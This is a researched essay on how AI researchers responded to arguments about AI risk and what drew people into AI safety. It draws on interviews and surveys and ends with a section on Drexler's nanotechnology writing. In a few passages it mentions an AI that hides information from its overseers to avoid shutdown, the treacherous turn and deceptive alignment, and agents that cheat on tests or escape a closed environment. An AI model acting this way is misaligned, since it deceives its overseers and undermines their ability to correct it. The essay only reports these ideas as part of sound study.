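In February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 of them from people with papers at the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, two of the most important in machine learning, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates contacted people by cold email and paid them for interviews of 40 to 60 minutes (Gates, 2022, *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*).

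Gates presented two arguments to the researchers, both close to Bostrom's, but used an AI chief executive as the example instead of a paperclip factory. In the first, people tell the AI to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money, but nobody knows how to express all of that mathematically. In the second, the AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It needs their approval, which they base on a one-page memo, so it leaves some information out.

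Popular writing about AI risk had apparently missed many of the people best placed to work on the problem. More than seven years after *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, about 76 percent of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. One reader of the transcripts commented that, in their experience, many AI researchers had read at least part of the book. Gates replied that most of the conference authors had not heard of alignment or thought much about the world in fifty years' time.

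Once they heard the arguments, the researchers were divided, often within their own minds. Fifty-five said at some point that the alignment argument was valid, and 58 said at some point that it was not. Since only 95 gave any answer, at least 18 must have said both within an hour. Their commonest objections to the two arguments were:

- Developers will solve alignment in the normal course of building AI.
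- People will test systems before releasing them and will catch the problems.
- Nobody would design an objective that gave a system reasons to resist shutdown.
- People aren't perfectly aligned with each other either, and AI doesn't need to be.

Bostrom had tried to answer the objection about testing with the treacherous turn, and the objection about design with the instrumental convergence thesis. But researchers who build systems have some reason to trust ordinary testing, and in 2022 there were few real examples of AI evading it. Another 17 interviewees thought that misuse by people was a bigger problem than misaligned AI.

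In late July, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51 percent) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 percent) said it had led them to do something new in their work. This is a remarkable result for one conversation, but the question didn't cover what the effect was. Some of the 42 may have found the subject more interesting than they expected, or may have come away with better reasons to reject the argument. About 45 percent of those who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with roughly 60 percent of everyone else. There was also no comparison group, and the follow-up came from Gates, the friendly interviewer who had paid them.

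The interviews produced few clear recruits. Of the 55 people who told Gates whether they would work on alignment, three already did and 13 were potentially interested, but none of those 13 later reported any new action at work. Nearly all of them had said they would first need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or some incentive. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* (2023), Gates concluded that researchers want concrete problems close to their current work, and that general philosophical ideas give them nothing to start on.

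Gates also found that almost no one was concerned unless they believed human-level AI would arrive at all. Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities and to have a higher h-index, a measure of how much other researchers cite someone's papers. Gates compared many variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. Still, they are evidence against the idea that only weak researchers took the arguments seriously.

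### Which introductions researchers liked

Later that year Gates and Collin Burns, a machine learning researcher, tested existing introductions to the subject. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022) describes a pilot in which about 28 randomly selected conference authors went through eight essays and talks and rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and found it informative. The table gives the approximate order on each question, with an equals sign for ties.

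| Essay or talk | Author | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *More Is Different for AI* | Jacob Steinhardt, machine learning researcher | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* | Vael Gates | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Sam Bowman, machine learning researcher | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| *Frequent Arguments About Alignment* | John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI | 3= | 2= | 4= |
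| *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Stuart Russell | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| *Current Work in AI Alignment* | Paul Christiano | 6= | not ranked | 4= |
| *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* | Ajeya Cotra, analyst at Open Philanthropy | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher at Open Philanthropy | 8 | 6= | 8 |

In their written comments, participants repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on existential risk or fear. Gates and Burns thought the pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were great, and noted that people in effective altruism liked them too, so their own taste was a poor guide to what machine learning researchers would like.

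The differences near the top are small. Steinhardt's average rating for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, and one reader calculated that a gap that large would arise by chance about 29 percent of the time. The true figure could be lower, because the calculation treated the ratings as coming from different people when the same people gave both sets. Everyone also went through the material in the same order, with Russell and Bowman first and Carlsmith before Cotra, so an early piece could have affected their reaction to a later one.

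Some readers raised the more serious objection that the best-liked pieces said less about extinction. Steinhardt's posts argue that AI systems gain qualitatively new abilities as they grow. They barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue for the danger directly. If researchers prefer texts that leave out most of the risk, a gentler introduction may win their approval without changing what they work on. The pilot can't settle this because participants rated how much they agreed with each piece, not whether it had changed their minds.

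Gates's own talk is a partial answer to the objection, because it was about alignment and existential risk throughout and came second. But it also reported what other machine learning researchers had said in the interviews, so the audience heard its own doubts discussed. Gates's name also appeared throughout the survey. Gates thought this had probably made little difference, since participants seemed happy to criticise, but they may have been kinder because Gates had not yet paid them.

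Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in machine learning at Tübingen, had reached similar conclusions after 100 to 200 conversations, talks and poster presentations. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022), he reports that people took him less seriously when he began with extinction and were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing what goes on inside a neural network. He writes that alarm about AI sounds to a newcomer like a claim that fertiliser will end civilisation, and that a listener who hears no detailed mechanism assumes the speaker wants attention.

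Even people who agreed with Hobbhahn that the problem was big rarely changed their work. Doctoral students need publications, and many thought safety research might not get them any. Some preferred to redescribe their existing project to sound like safety work. These obstacles came from how universities hire and promote people, so better writing alone would not have removed them.

### Field's survey of why experts disagree

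In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked specialists for their opinions and tested their knowledge of the arguments. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent were safety researchers, mostly from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to.

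Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 33 percent said the same of the alignment problem. The abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results this is the share who knew at least "a fair amount" about it. Fifty-one percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some people accepted the idea without being familiar with the term.

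Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off and thought that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw future AI as an agent that would acquire drives of its own. The two views overlapped. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. Someone could reasonably hold both positions by thinking that the danger is real but that the news exaggerates it.

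People who knew the safety literature less well were less worried, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Worried people also have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers in the sample both knew safety terms and worried about the risks, which would produce some correlation even if reading changed no one's mind.

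The survey also included an experiment in which respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts: Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, computer scientist Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic near-future scenario, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and respondents reacted similarly to all four texts.

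Field takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews resist change. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and groups that small can reliably reveal only large effects. Alexander's readers moved by half a point out of ten, and Field would almost certainly have missed a change that small. The experiment therefore doesn't show that specialists are harder to persuade than the public.

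Respondents' comments show more clearly what put them off. One complained that predictions of order-of-magnitude improvements within a few years smelled of Kurzweil. Aschenbrenner uses this style of argument heavily. Another respondent wrote that anyone with "a scientific brain" knows not to extrapolate from a graph like that. Respondents would probably have raised the same objection to Urban's essay, which uses curves from Kurzweil.

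### The content of the texts and the standing of their authors

Specialists may have preferred some texts because of their content or because of who wrote them. These explanations are hard to separate, since machine learning researchers tend to write technically and philosophers tend to write philosophically. Participants in the pilot could also see the authors' names. One reader suggested that people call a claim "speculative" or "philosophical" when it comes from someone they don't respect, but would call the same claim deep if it came from someone they admired.

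Several results suggest that researchers took arguments more seriously when the source had academic standing. Participants in the pilot asked to hear from AI researchers. Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, got the best reception of the four authors in Field's experiment, though he was also the only one who set out the alignment problem calmly. Hobbhahn found that people took him more seriously once he could point to respected academics such as Steinhardt and Bowman. He also found that doctoral students and postdocs tended to ignore blog posts but took papers seriously, even without peer review. Gates thought that being a Stanford postdoc who knew the technical arguments had probably helped in the interviews.

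Standing can't be the whole explanation, however. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop a widely used method of training language models on human feedback, yet participants in the pilot liked his talk no better than Cotra's essay. Gates, who was not an AI researcher, came second. Hobbhahn's experience is the best evidence that content mattered, because he was the speaker each time and did worse when he began with extinction. But he didn't choose his openings at random or count the results, so this is only an impression.

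A writer's standing most likely gets a text read, and its content then determines how readers respond. An experiment could test this by giving two random groups the same essay under different bylines. A reader proposed this to Gates, who agreed that status mattered but doubted there would be enough money or access to researchers to run it.

Specialists distrusted the stories and large claims that attracted the public to popular books. Even so, few of Gates's interviewees were nearly as hostile as leading chemists had been toward Drexler, and 95 percent of those Gates emailed months later replied.

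### Where researchers' opinions stand

The best-known figures on researchers' views come from AI Impacts, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. Kestin and Soares report a median estimate of 5 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, among the 1,321 who received one version of the question. The mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave very high numbers.

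Some specialists criticize the survey itself. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says the survey focuses on how much to worry instead of analysing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, objects that the survey asks about extinction without saying how it would happen. Hobbhahn's listeners had made the same complaint about his pitch.

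*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 researchers conducted in June and July 2024. The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6 percent, followed by other misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. On a separate question, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

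The 3.4 percent figure for existential risk depends partly on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They counted alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety fears (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0) as separate categories. Together with existential risk, these add up to 12 percent, slightly more than malicious use. That total is an upper limit, because one answer could fall into several categories and some of these answers had nothing to do with catastrophe. Most researchers still worried most about something else, but existential risk looks less marginal than it does from the 3.4 percent figure alone.

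The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still name misinformation as the greatest worry. Each survey had a low response rate or relied on volunteers, so either could have attracted people with unusually strong opinions.

Opinion seems to have moved since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This isn't directly comparable with the 2024 results, because someone could want a slowdown out of concern about jobs or misuse. But Gates's interviewees, many of whom expected ordinary development to solve the problem, would have been unlikely to call for one in such numbers.

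Researchers with high standing have also become more outspoken. Two days after Coxon's thread appeared, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had worked on alignment for years, so he had mainly changed his view of how soon the danger would come. Bengio is a better example of a changed mind, since he was among the doubters when Brundage reviewed *Superintelligence* and signed the call to prohibit superintelligence ten years later.

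The popular writing probably explains only part of this shift. By 2022, Hobbhahn had noticed that academics were easier to talk to than three years before. He thought a better pitch or more seniority might have helped, but also that AI had become good enough for people to picture the danger. By late 2026, researchers could watch AI agents cheat on tests and break out of a closed environment, so they no longer had to rely on a philosopher's thought experiment.

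## What surveys say brought people into the field

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI. By 2025 more than a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. If "a few dozen" means about 35, the field grew by roughly half every year for eight years.

By 2017, *Superintelligence* and Urban's essay had been out for two or three years and clearly hadn't brought many recruits into the field. They may have done so later, because a student who read either at nineteen would have needed several years to qualify. But ChatGPT also came out during those eight years, and 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to public interest in AI and much of it to field-building. Dates alone can't separate these causes, so several organisations have asked recruits what brought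 them in.

### Open Philanthropy's survey of 217 people

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom were doing or considering work on humanity's long-term future. Such work includes preventing engineered pandemics as well as reducing AI risk. Rose, who ran the survey, mostly invited people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers knew and expected to have unusually valuable careers.

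Rose measured influence in four ways:

| Measure | How it worked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | Respondents named the four things since their early teens that had most increased the good they expected to do | Answers varied so much that even a leading influence got few votes |
| Mentions | Rose counted the respondents who brought up an influence anywhere in their free answers | A passing mention counts as much as a turning point |
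| Impact points | Respondents rated 34 listed influences, from −10 for "hindered a lot" to +10 for "helped a lot" | The list may suggest answers, and the scale is arbitrary |
| Top influences | Respondents chose up to three of the 34 | The list may suggest answers |

The list affected the answers. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents worked from the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they wrote freely. It had put its own name on the list and could see who had given which answer. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named one organisation or author as a top factor and then ranked a different one above it when they saw the list. Rose recommended giving the four measures about equal weight and treating all of them with some suspicion.

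Books, blogs and other content received 20 to 30 percent of the credit given to the 34 listed influences. Organisations received 60 to 70 percent, and discussion groups and online forums received 10 to 20 percent. On the first measure, respondents could also name individuals who had talked to or advised them. When Rose included these individuals, content's share fell to about 15 percent, half the individuals' share.

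Even 15 percent overstates the role of content in respondents' lives as a whole. They named 867 top factors, and only about 38 percent of these were individuals or items on the list. The rest ranged from medical school to "my mom". The listed content therefore accounted for about 6 percent of all the factors:

0.15 × 0.38 × 867 ≈ 49 factors

At most about 23 percent of respondents put any of these works among the four most important influences on their lives, assuming 49 different people each named one. Some of the works weren't about AI. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose books argue for helping the world's poor and treating animals better, was one of the three most influential authors.

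The other two were Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Their works ranked alongside organisations, including 80,000 Hours and Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute, and did at least as well as OpenAI and LessWrong on most measures. Rose did not adjust the rankings for cost. An author who does as well as an organisation with paid staff has achieved a lot for the money, but few authors can expect to do so. OpenAI's ranking also depends on what counts as a good outcome, because its employees tended to say that their employer had increased the good they did. Someone who thinks the readers who founded AI companies made the world more dangerous would score those answers differently.

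### First contact

Rose also asked how respondents had first come across effective altruism or related ideas, such as Bostrom's work on existential risk. In Open Philanthropy's results, the median year of first contact was 2015 and the median age was 20. The year fits the period just after *Superintelligence* and Urban's essay, but it also reflects how Rose chose the sample. The advisers suggested people who had come to their attention since 2017, and anyone who first heard of the ideas only a year or two before the survey had little time to get noticed.

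Another person played some part in 79 of the 217 first contacts, or 36 percent. The true share is probably higher, because many respondents who named the 80,000 Hours website did not say how they found it. No single person introduced more than two respondents, so a few recruiters can't explain the result.

It is often hard to say whether a person or a text deserves the credit. If a friend recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and the respondent loved it and went on to LessWrong, Rose credited the story. Rose credited the friend only if they had done much more than recommend it. Rose later wondered whether this rule was a mistake.

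Rose did not include Urban's blog, Wait But Why, on the survey's list of 34, and only a few respondents wrote that it had been important to them. But half as many people credited the blog with their first contact as credited Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. Rose called the blog "surprisingly effective" at introducing people. Some of the people it introduced had read Urban's essay on superintelligence, while others had read his essay on choosing a career, which linked to 80,000 Hours.

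Bostrom's work showed almost the reverse pattern. It was among the strongest influences overall, but fewer respondents had first met the ideas through it than through a class at school or university. Most of the people it influenced had apparently heard of the subject elsewhere and read Bostrom when they were already interested.

### Surveys of effective altruists and alignment readers

A larger series of surveys has covered effective altruists since 2014. In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6 percent had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 13.5 percent from 80,000 Hours, and 13.1 percent from a book, article or blog post. By 2024 the leading two were nearly level, at 18 and 16 percent. LessWrong's share fell the most, from 39 percent of respondents in the 2014 survey to fewer than 10 percent in 2024.

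These surveys are a poor guide to recruitment into AI safety. Many effective altruists give to health charities or work on animal welfare, and many AI safety researchers have never belonged to the movement. Among people in the 2024 survey who named an author as their introduction to effective altruism, about 35 percent named Singer and fewer than 4 percent named Yudkowsky. Two survey teams disagree, in the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, about whether the most committed effective altruists favour work on the long-term future.

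A small survey from 2022 is more directly relevant. The host of a podcast on alignment research asked people which books, courses and other resources they had spent more than half an hour on, and how useful each had been on a scale from 0 to 4. Ninety-nine people gave ratings. When resources were ranked by average rating multiplied by number of users, *Superintelligence* practically tied for first with the 80,000 Hours podcast because so many people had read it. Its average rating was 2.6, and its combined score implies about 64 readers. Conversations with researchers at conferences averaged 3.1 but had only about 35 users.

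Professional researchers in the same survey were most likely to recommend the AI Safety Fundamentals course to newcomers, followed by Rob Miles's YouTube videos, which explain alignment to a general audience. *Superintelligence* was well behind both. However, people rated only the resources they had chosen to use, and the survey didn't include anyone who had disliked Bostrom's book enough to leave the field.

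### Coefficient Giving's later survey

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, repeated its survey in 2023 with 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks in general or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by Bergal, a grantmaker there, reports that 60 percent of them named, among their top four influences, a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. The 80,000 Hours guide gives this result as over 60 percent of several hundred people in the field naming a specific field-building project among the most important influences on their choice of path.

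| Influence | Share who put it in their top four | People |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| Writing by Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism | 5% | 17 |
| Singer's writing | 4% | 14 |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| Ord's writing | 4% | 12 |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 3% | 9 |
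| MATS, a research training programme | 2% | 6 |
| AI Safety Fundamentals online course | 2% | 5 |

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ord together account for 61 answers, so at most 19 percent of respondents named any of the three. Yudkowsky's lead over Bostrom may partly reflect timing. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. By then, *Superintelligence* was no longer new, but Yudkowsky was still publishing and people were still discovering his older essays.

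Bergal warns that these answers may be skewed. The organisers found some respondents through the same field-building organisations they were evaluating, and people who know that a funder is asking may think of the projects it funds. Bergal's team also has an interest in the result, since it gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and the article urges more people to take up field-building. So does 80,000 Hours, which was the second most common answer. The 60 percent figure is probably too high for the field as a whole.

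The division between writing and field-building is also less clear than the table suggests. 80,000 Hours counts as an organisation, but many people know it as a website of articles. Student groups discuss books and sometimes give them away. Gabriel Wu, now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, received a copy of *The Precipice* on arriving at Harvard and joined a group that met weekly to talk about existential risk. Hobbhahn, who later collected academics' reactions to AI safety, got *Superintelligence* from someone in his first week at university in 2015.

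The career stories Bergal collected suggest how writing and personal contact work together. Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story at 14 and found LessWrong and effective altruism through it. Years later, Nanda still thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours led to introductions to people in the field, and a year of internships made it seem like a realistic job. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research had known from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime. He began to consider a career in the field after he joined a student reading group at Harvard and made most of his close friends there.

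Both people had encountered the idea years before it affected their plans, and they needed other people who treated it as an ordinary job before they acted on it. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, gives a book more credit. He says *The Precipice* convinced him that AI was the most pressing existential risk, and he ranks it second among his influences, behind a university group and ahead of a workshop that brought him from Australia to California. Bergal chose these people because their work seemed valuable and acknowledges that the stories are cherry-picked, so they illustrate how reading can lead to a career but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

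### *AI 2027*, videos and courses

The 2023 survey predates *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. 80,000 Hours lists *AI 2027* among the projects that are often someone's first introduction to AI safety, but gives no numbers. The best figures on its wider audience are for 80,000 Hours' 2025 YouTube film about the scenario. By December, the film had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, according to the video team's own review. That averages about nine and a half minutes per view, or 29 percent of the film.

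The team said it had no good data on who was watching or whether the film changed what anyone did. It estimated that an hour of viewing was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, which would make the 1.4 million hours of viewing worth between about 4,700 and 470,000 hours of reading. The film cost about $160,000 including staff time, so it may have been an excellent way to find recruits even near the bottom of that range, or it may have entertained millions of people without any lasting effect.

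Other groups pay to reach the audiences of established video makers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a British non-profit, had received just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. But it is harder to gain recruits this way than views. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had cut its spending on YouTube sponsorships and online advertising after analysing their impact.

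Courses reach far fewer people, but their organizers can track what participants do afterward. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. That is hard to reconcile with a field of just over 1,000 people in 2025, unless almost everyone in it took a BlueDot course or the two counts use very different definitions. Many of these participants would have found such jobs anyway. 80,000 Hours suggests crediting BlueDot with about 100 careers, on the unmeasured assumption that the courses made each of them 10 percent more likely to join the field.

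People who sign up for a course have usually already heard the argument about AI risk. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that the vast majority of respondents to a survey about the AI Safety Fundamentals course planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship afterwards. The course can help them get one. Several heads of organisations said in 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give talented applicants enough background in AI for jobs outside technical research.

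Demand for research training has grown quickly too. MATS (2026) had about 2,200 applicants for its summer programme and took about 120 fellows, or 5.5 percent. *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that applications grow by a factor of 1.8 a year, which would be about sixfold over three years. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a roughly twentyfold rise over three years. The two figures may cover different years or kinds of application.

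### The people who were put off

Nearly everyone in these surveys had joined the field or was on the way to joining it. Rose acknowledged that the 2020 data mainly covered "success stories" and included little about people who started towards such work and turned back. This omission could make a harmful text look helpful. Suppose an essay persuades 10 students to enter the field and puts off 30 others who would have entered later on a friend's advice. A survey of the field would include the 10 and none of the 30, although the essay had left the field with 20 fewer people.

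This matters most for writing that provokes strong reactions. As the bell-curve example showed, a small rise in average concern can produce many more committed readers, but the same text may also drive away people who would have been useful. Rose found signs of this even among those who stayed. Ten of the 34 listed influences had ties to the rationalist community. Respondents tended to feel negatively about these more often than about the others, and more often said these had hindered them. Some of the ten still had a large positive effect overall, and a few were popular with nearly everyone.

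David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics had dismissed the people worried about existential risk as "very fringe". He has also written that unsupported claims on LessWrong led some established researchers to conclude that its users were confident and ignorant. LessWrong brought in many early recruits, but it may also have discouraged some of the machine learning specialists the field most needed from joining.

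80,000 Hours thinks it is fairly rare for someone to give up on AI safety after one bad impression, and that even a mediocre introduction often makes people curious. It may be right, but it admits in the same passage that people who don't get involved are hard to survey. It also suggests that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives. A student group could test whether a book draws people in or puts them off by giving it to a random half of its new members and asking everyone a few years later what they were doing, including those who had stopped coming.

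Selection also affects what the field believes. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who expect AGI to be very far off have less reason to become leaders in AI safety, and that people who worry about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists instead. The leaders who estimated the danger had therefore joined the field because they already thought it was serious.

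### Who joined, and whether the field is too closed

Most early recruits to technical research came from a few academic subjects. Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, interviewed eleven researchers, and all had studied STEM subjects, mostly computer science or mathematics. Three had dropped out of doctoral programmes. All were familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in at least one of them.

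Recruits also came disproportionately from a few famous universities. In Rose's survey, the effective altruism groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55 percent of all the credit given to such groups. This partly reflects who was invited to take it, since Open Philanthropy's advisers were more likely to know people from those universities. Most of the jobs are in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Transformer, so recruits from elsewhere may have to move, as Kidd did.

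In effective altruism, at least, men and women tended to arrive by different routes. In the 2022 survey, 18.4 percent of men had first heard of it from someone they knew, compared with 30.2 percent of women and people of other genders. The overall figure was 22.6 percent, which implies that nearly two-thirds of respondents were men. In 2024 men were about twice as likely as women to have come through LessWrong and almost three times as likely to have come through Scott Alexander's blog. A field that recruited mainly through those two sites would probably have been even more male than one that recruited through friends.

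Critics say the field has become a closed circle. Transformer, like Freethink before it, criticises the field's dependence on a few donors. Coefficient Giving alone has granted more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Transformer adds that researchers, funders and company staff often live together, date or used to work together. Many researchers publish on LessWrong before they submit to a journal, if they submit at all, so people who share their assumptions are often the first to check their work. Transformer also cites a paper that compares research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers who badly wanted to find something saw more than was there.

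Newcomers describe a similar problem with hiring. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. Five of those 7 described screening for values by asking about events attended, programmes completed or familiarity with the community's vocabulary. Vocabulary questions are easier for someone who has read the Sequences and spent years on LessWrong than for someone whose experience is in managing epidemics. A public health specialist who commented on the article had heard from several people that former government employees were "too rigid and rule-bound" for AI safety.

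The field's defenders have some good answers. For about a decade, hardly anyone else wanted to work on AI risk, so the people who did were bound to know each other. They also work on models that change within months. Hobbhahn, who now runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI are like three years elsewhere. Employers also have reasons to be cautious. One organisation received 670 applications for one job, and some candidates with impressive CVs did badly in work trials. Most of the applicants interviewed had come forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so they were probably more frustrated than average.

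The need for speed is a good reason to publish online before peer review, but a much weaker one for asking applicants for a project manager job which conferences they have attended, especially when jobs stay open for months. A group whose members read the same authors and apply to the same funders can also share blind spots, and working faster does not correct them.

### Early reading and the choice of research problems

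Reading did not generally determine research topics, but a few people moved toward the problems of the authors they had read. Alex Turner, one of Nonlinear's eleven interviewees, read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story in 2016 and *Superintelligence* in 2017, while studying for a doctorate in AI on an unrelated topic. He then worked through the mathematics in MIRI's research guide, changed supervisors and moved his doctorate to safety. Stephen Casper switched from biology to statistics and machine learning after reading Bostrom. Three of the eleven named *Superintelligence* as especially important to their decision, as many as named 80,000 Hours.

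Ondrej Bajgar's path was less direct. Urban's essay convinced him that AI was hugely important, so he taught himself machine learning, though not safety, and took a job improving language systems at IBM. He began to worry only later, at large AI conferences, where he saw how fast the field was moving and how little attention people paid to the long-term effects. A survey of safety researchers would count Bajgar as someone Wait But Why brought into the field, although the essay first led him to spend several years working on the technology it warned about.

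Once people had entered the field, mentors and technical papers seem to have influenced their choice of topics more than popular books did. Nanda took up mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, under Chris Olah at Anthropic. Ethan Perez moved towards safety after reading a technical paper on having AI systems debate each other. John Wentworth was already studying the nature of agency when MIRI published a series on it, so the series probably did more to confirm his interest than to create it. Dan Hendrycks chose deep learning when most of the safety community was working on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

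Funders and employers also affect which problems attract recruits. Hendrycks, who now directs CAIS, considers the recent rush into mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Academic specialists in language processing complain that the newcomers keep rediscovering existing methods. In 2024, two of those specialists, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, said the topic attracts people because "there is free pizza", students need advisers, and funders need people to fund.

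Hobbhahn's work has the most plausible link to an idea in the popular books. During the MATS programme in 2023, Hobbhahn concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI only appears to share its makers' goals, and founded Apollo because nobody was testing for it. Deceptive alignment is close to the treacherous turn that Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence*, which Hobbhahn had owned since 2015. But between 2015 and 2023, Hobbhahn had also trained in machine learning, received a grant and talked to many researchers who worried about the same thing. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, Hobbhahn named those researchers, the grant and MATS, and did not mention the book.

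## How popular writing shaped fears of nanotechnology

Long before *Superintelligence*, a popular book about a dangerous technology drew at least one eminent scientist into the field. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996, read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 and later told Drexler that it was the "trigger event" for Smalley's work in nanotechnology. He also accused Drexler of having "scared our children". Both remarks come from an exchange of letters in Baum's *Nanotechnology* (2003), a cover story for the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Readers could find reasons for either reaction in the book, because Drexler thought the same machines could build almost anything cheaply and could also destroy the living world.

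### Machines that copy themselves

Coal and diamond consist of the same atoms in different arrangements, and roughly the same is true of a tumour and healthy tissue. In *Engines Of Creation*, Drexler complained that existing technology could only handle atoms in "unruly herds". Living cells have finer control because they already contain programmable machines of molecular size, called ribosomes, which read instructions from a strand of RNA and join amino acids in the right order. Drexler expected engineers to design new proteins first and then use them to build tougher machines, which he called assemblers.

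An assembler would look like a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape whose pattern controls when the arm moves and which tool it uses. Conveyors bring small groups of atoms to the arm, which presses them onto the unfinished product, where they bond on contact. If the tape holds instructions for building the assembler, the tape reader, the other machinery and the tape itself, the whole system can copy itself. A self-copying factory of ordinary size would have to make its own computer chips, which takes a huge amount of equipment. A molecular one avoids this problem because its smallest parts are atoms, which come ready-made.

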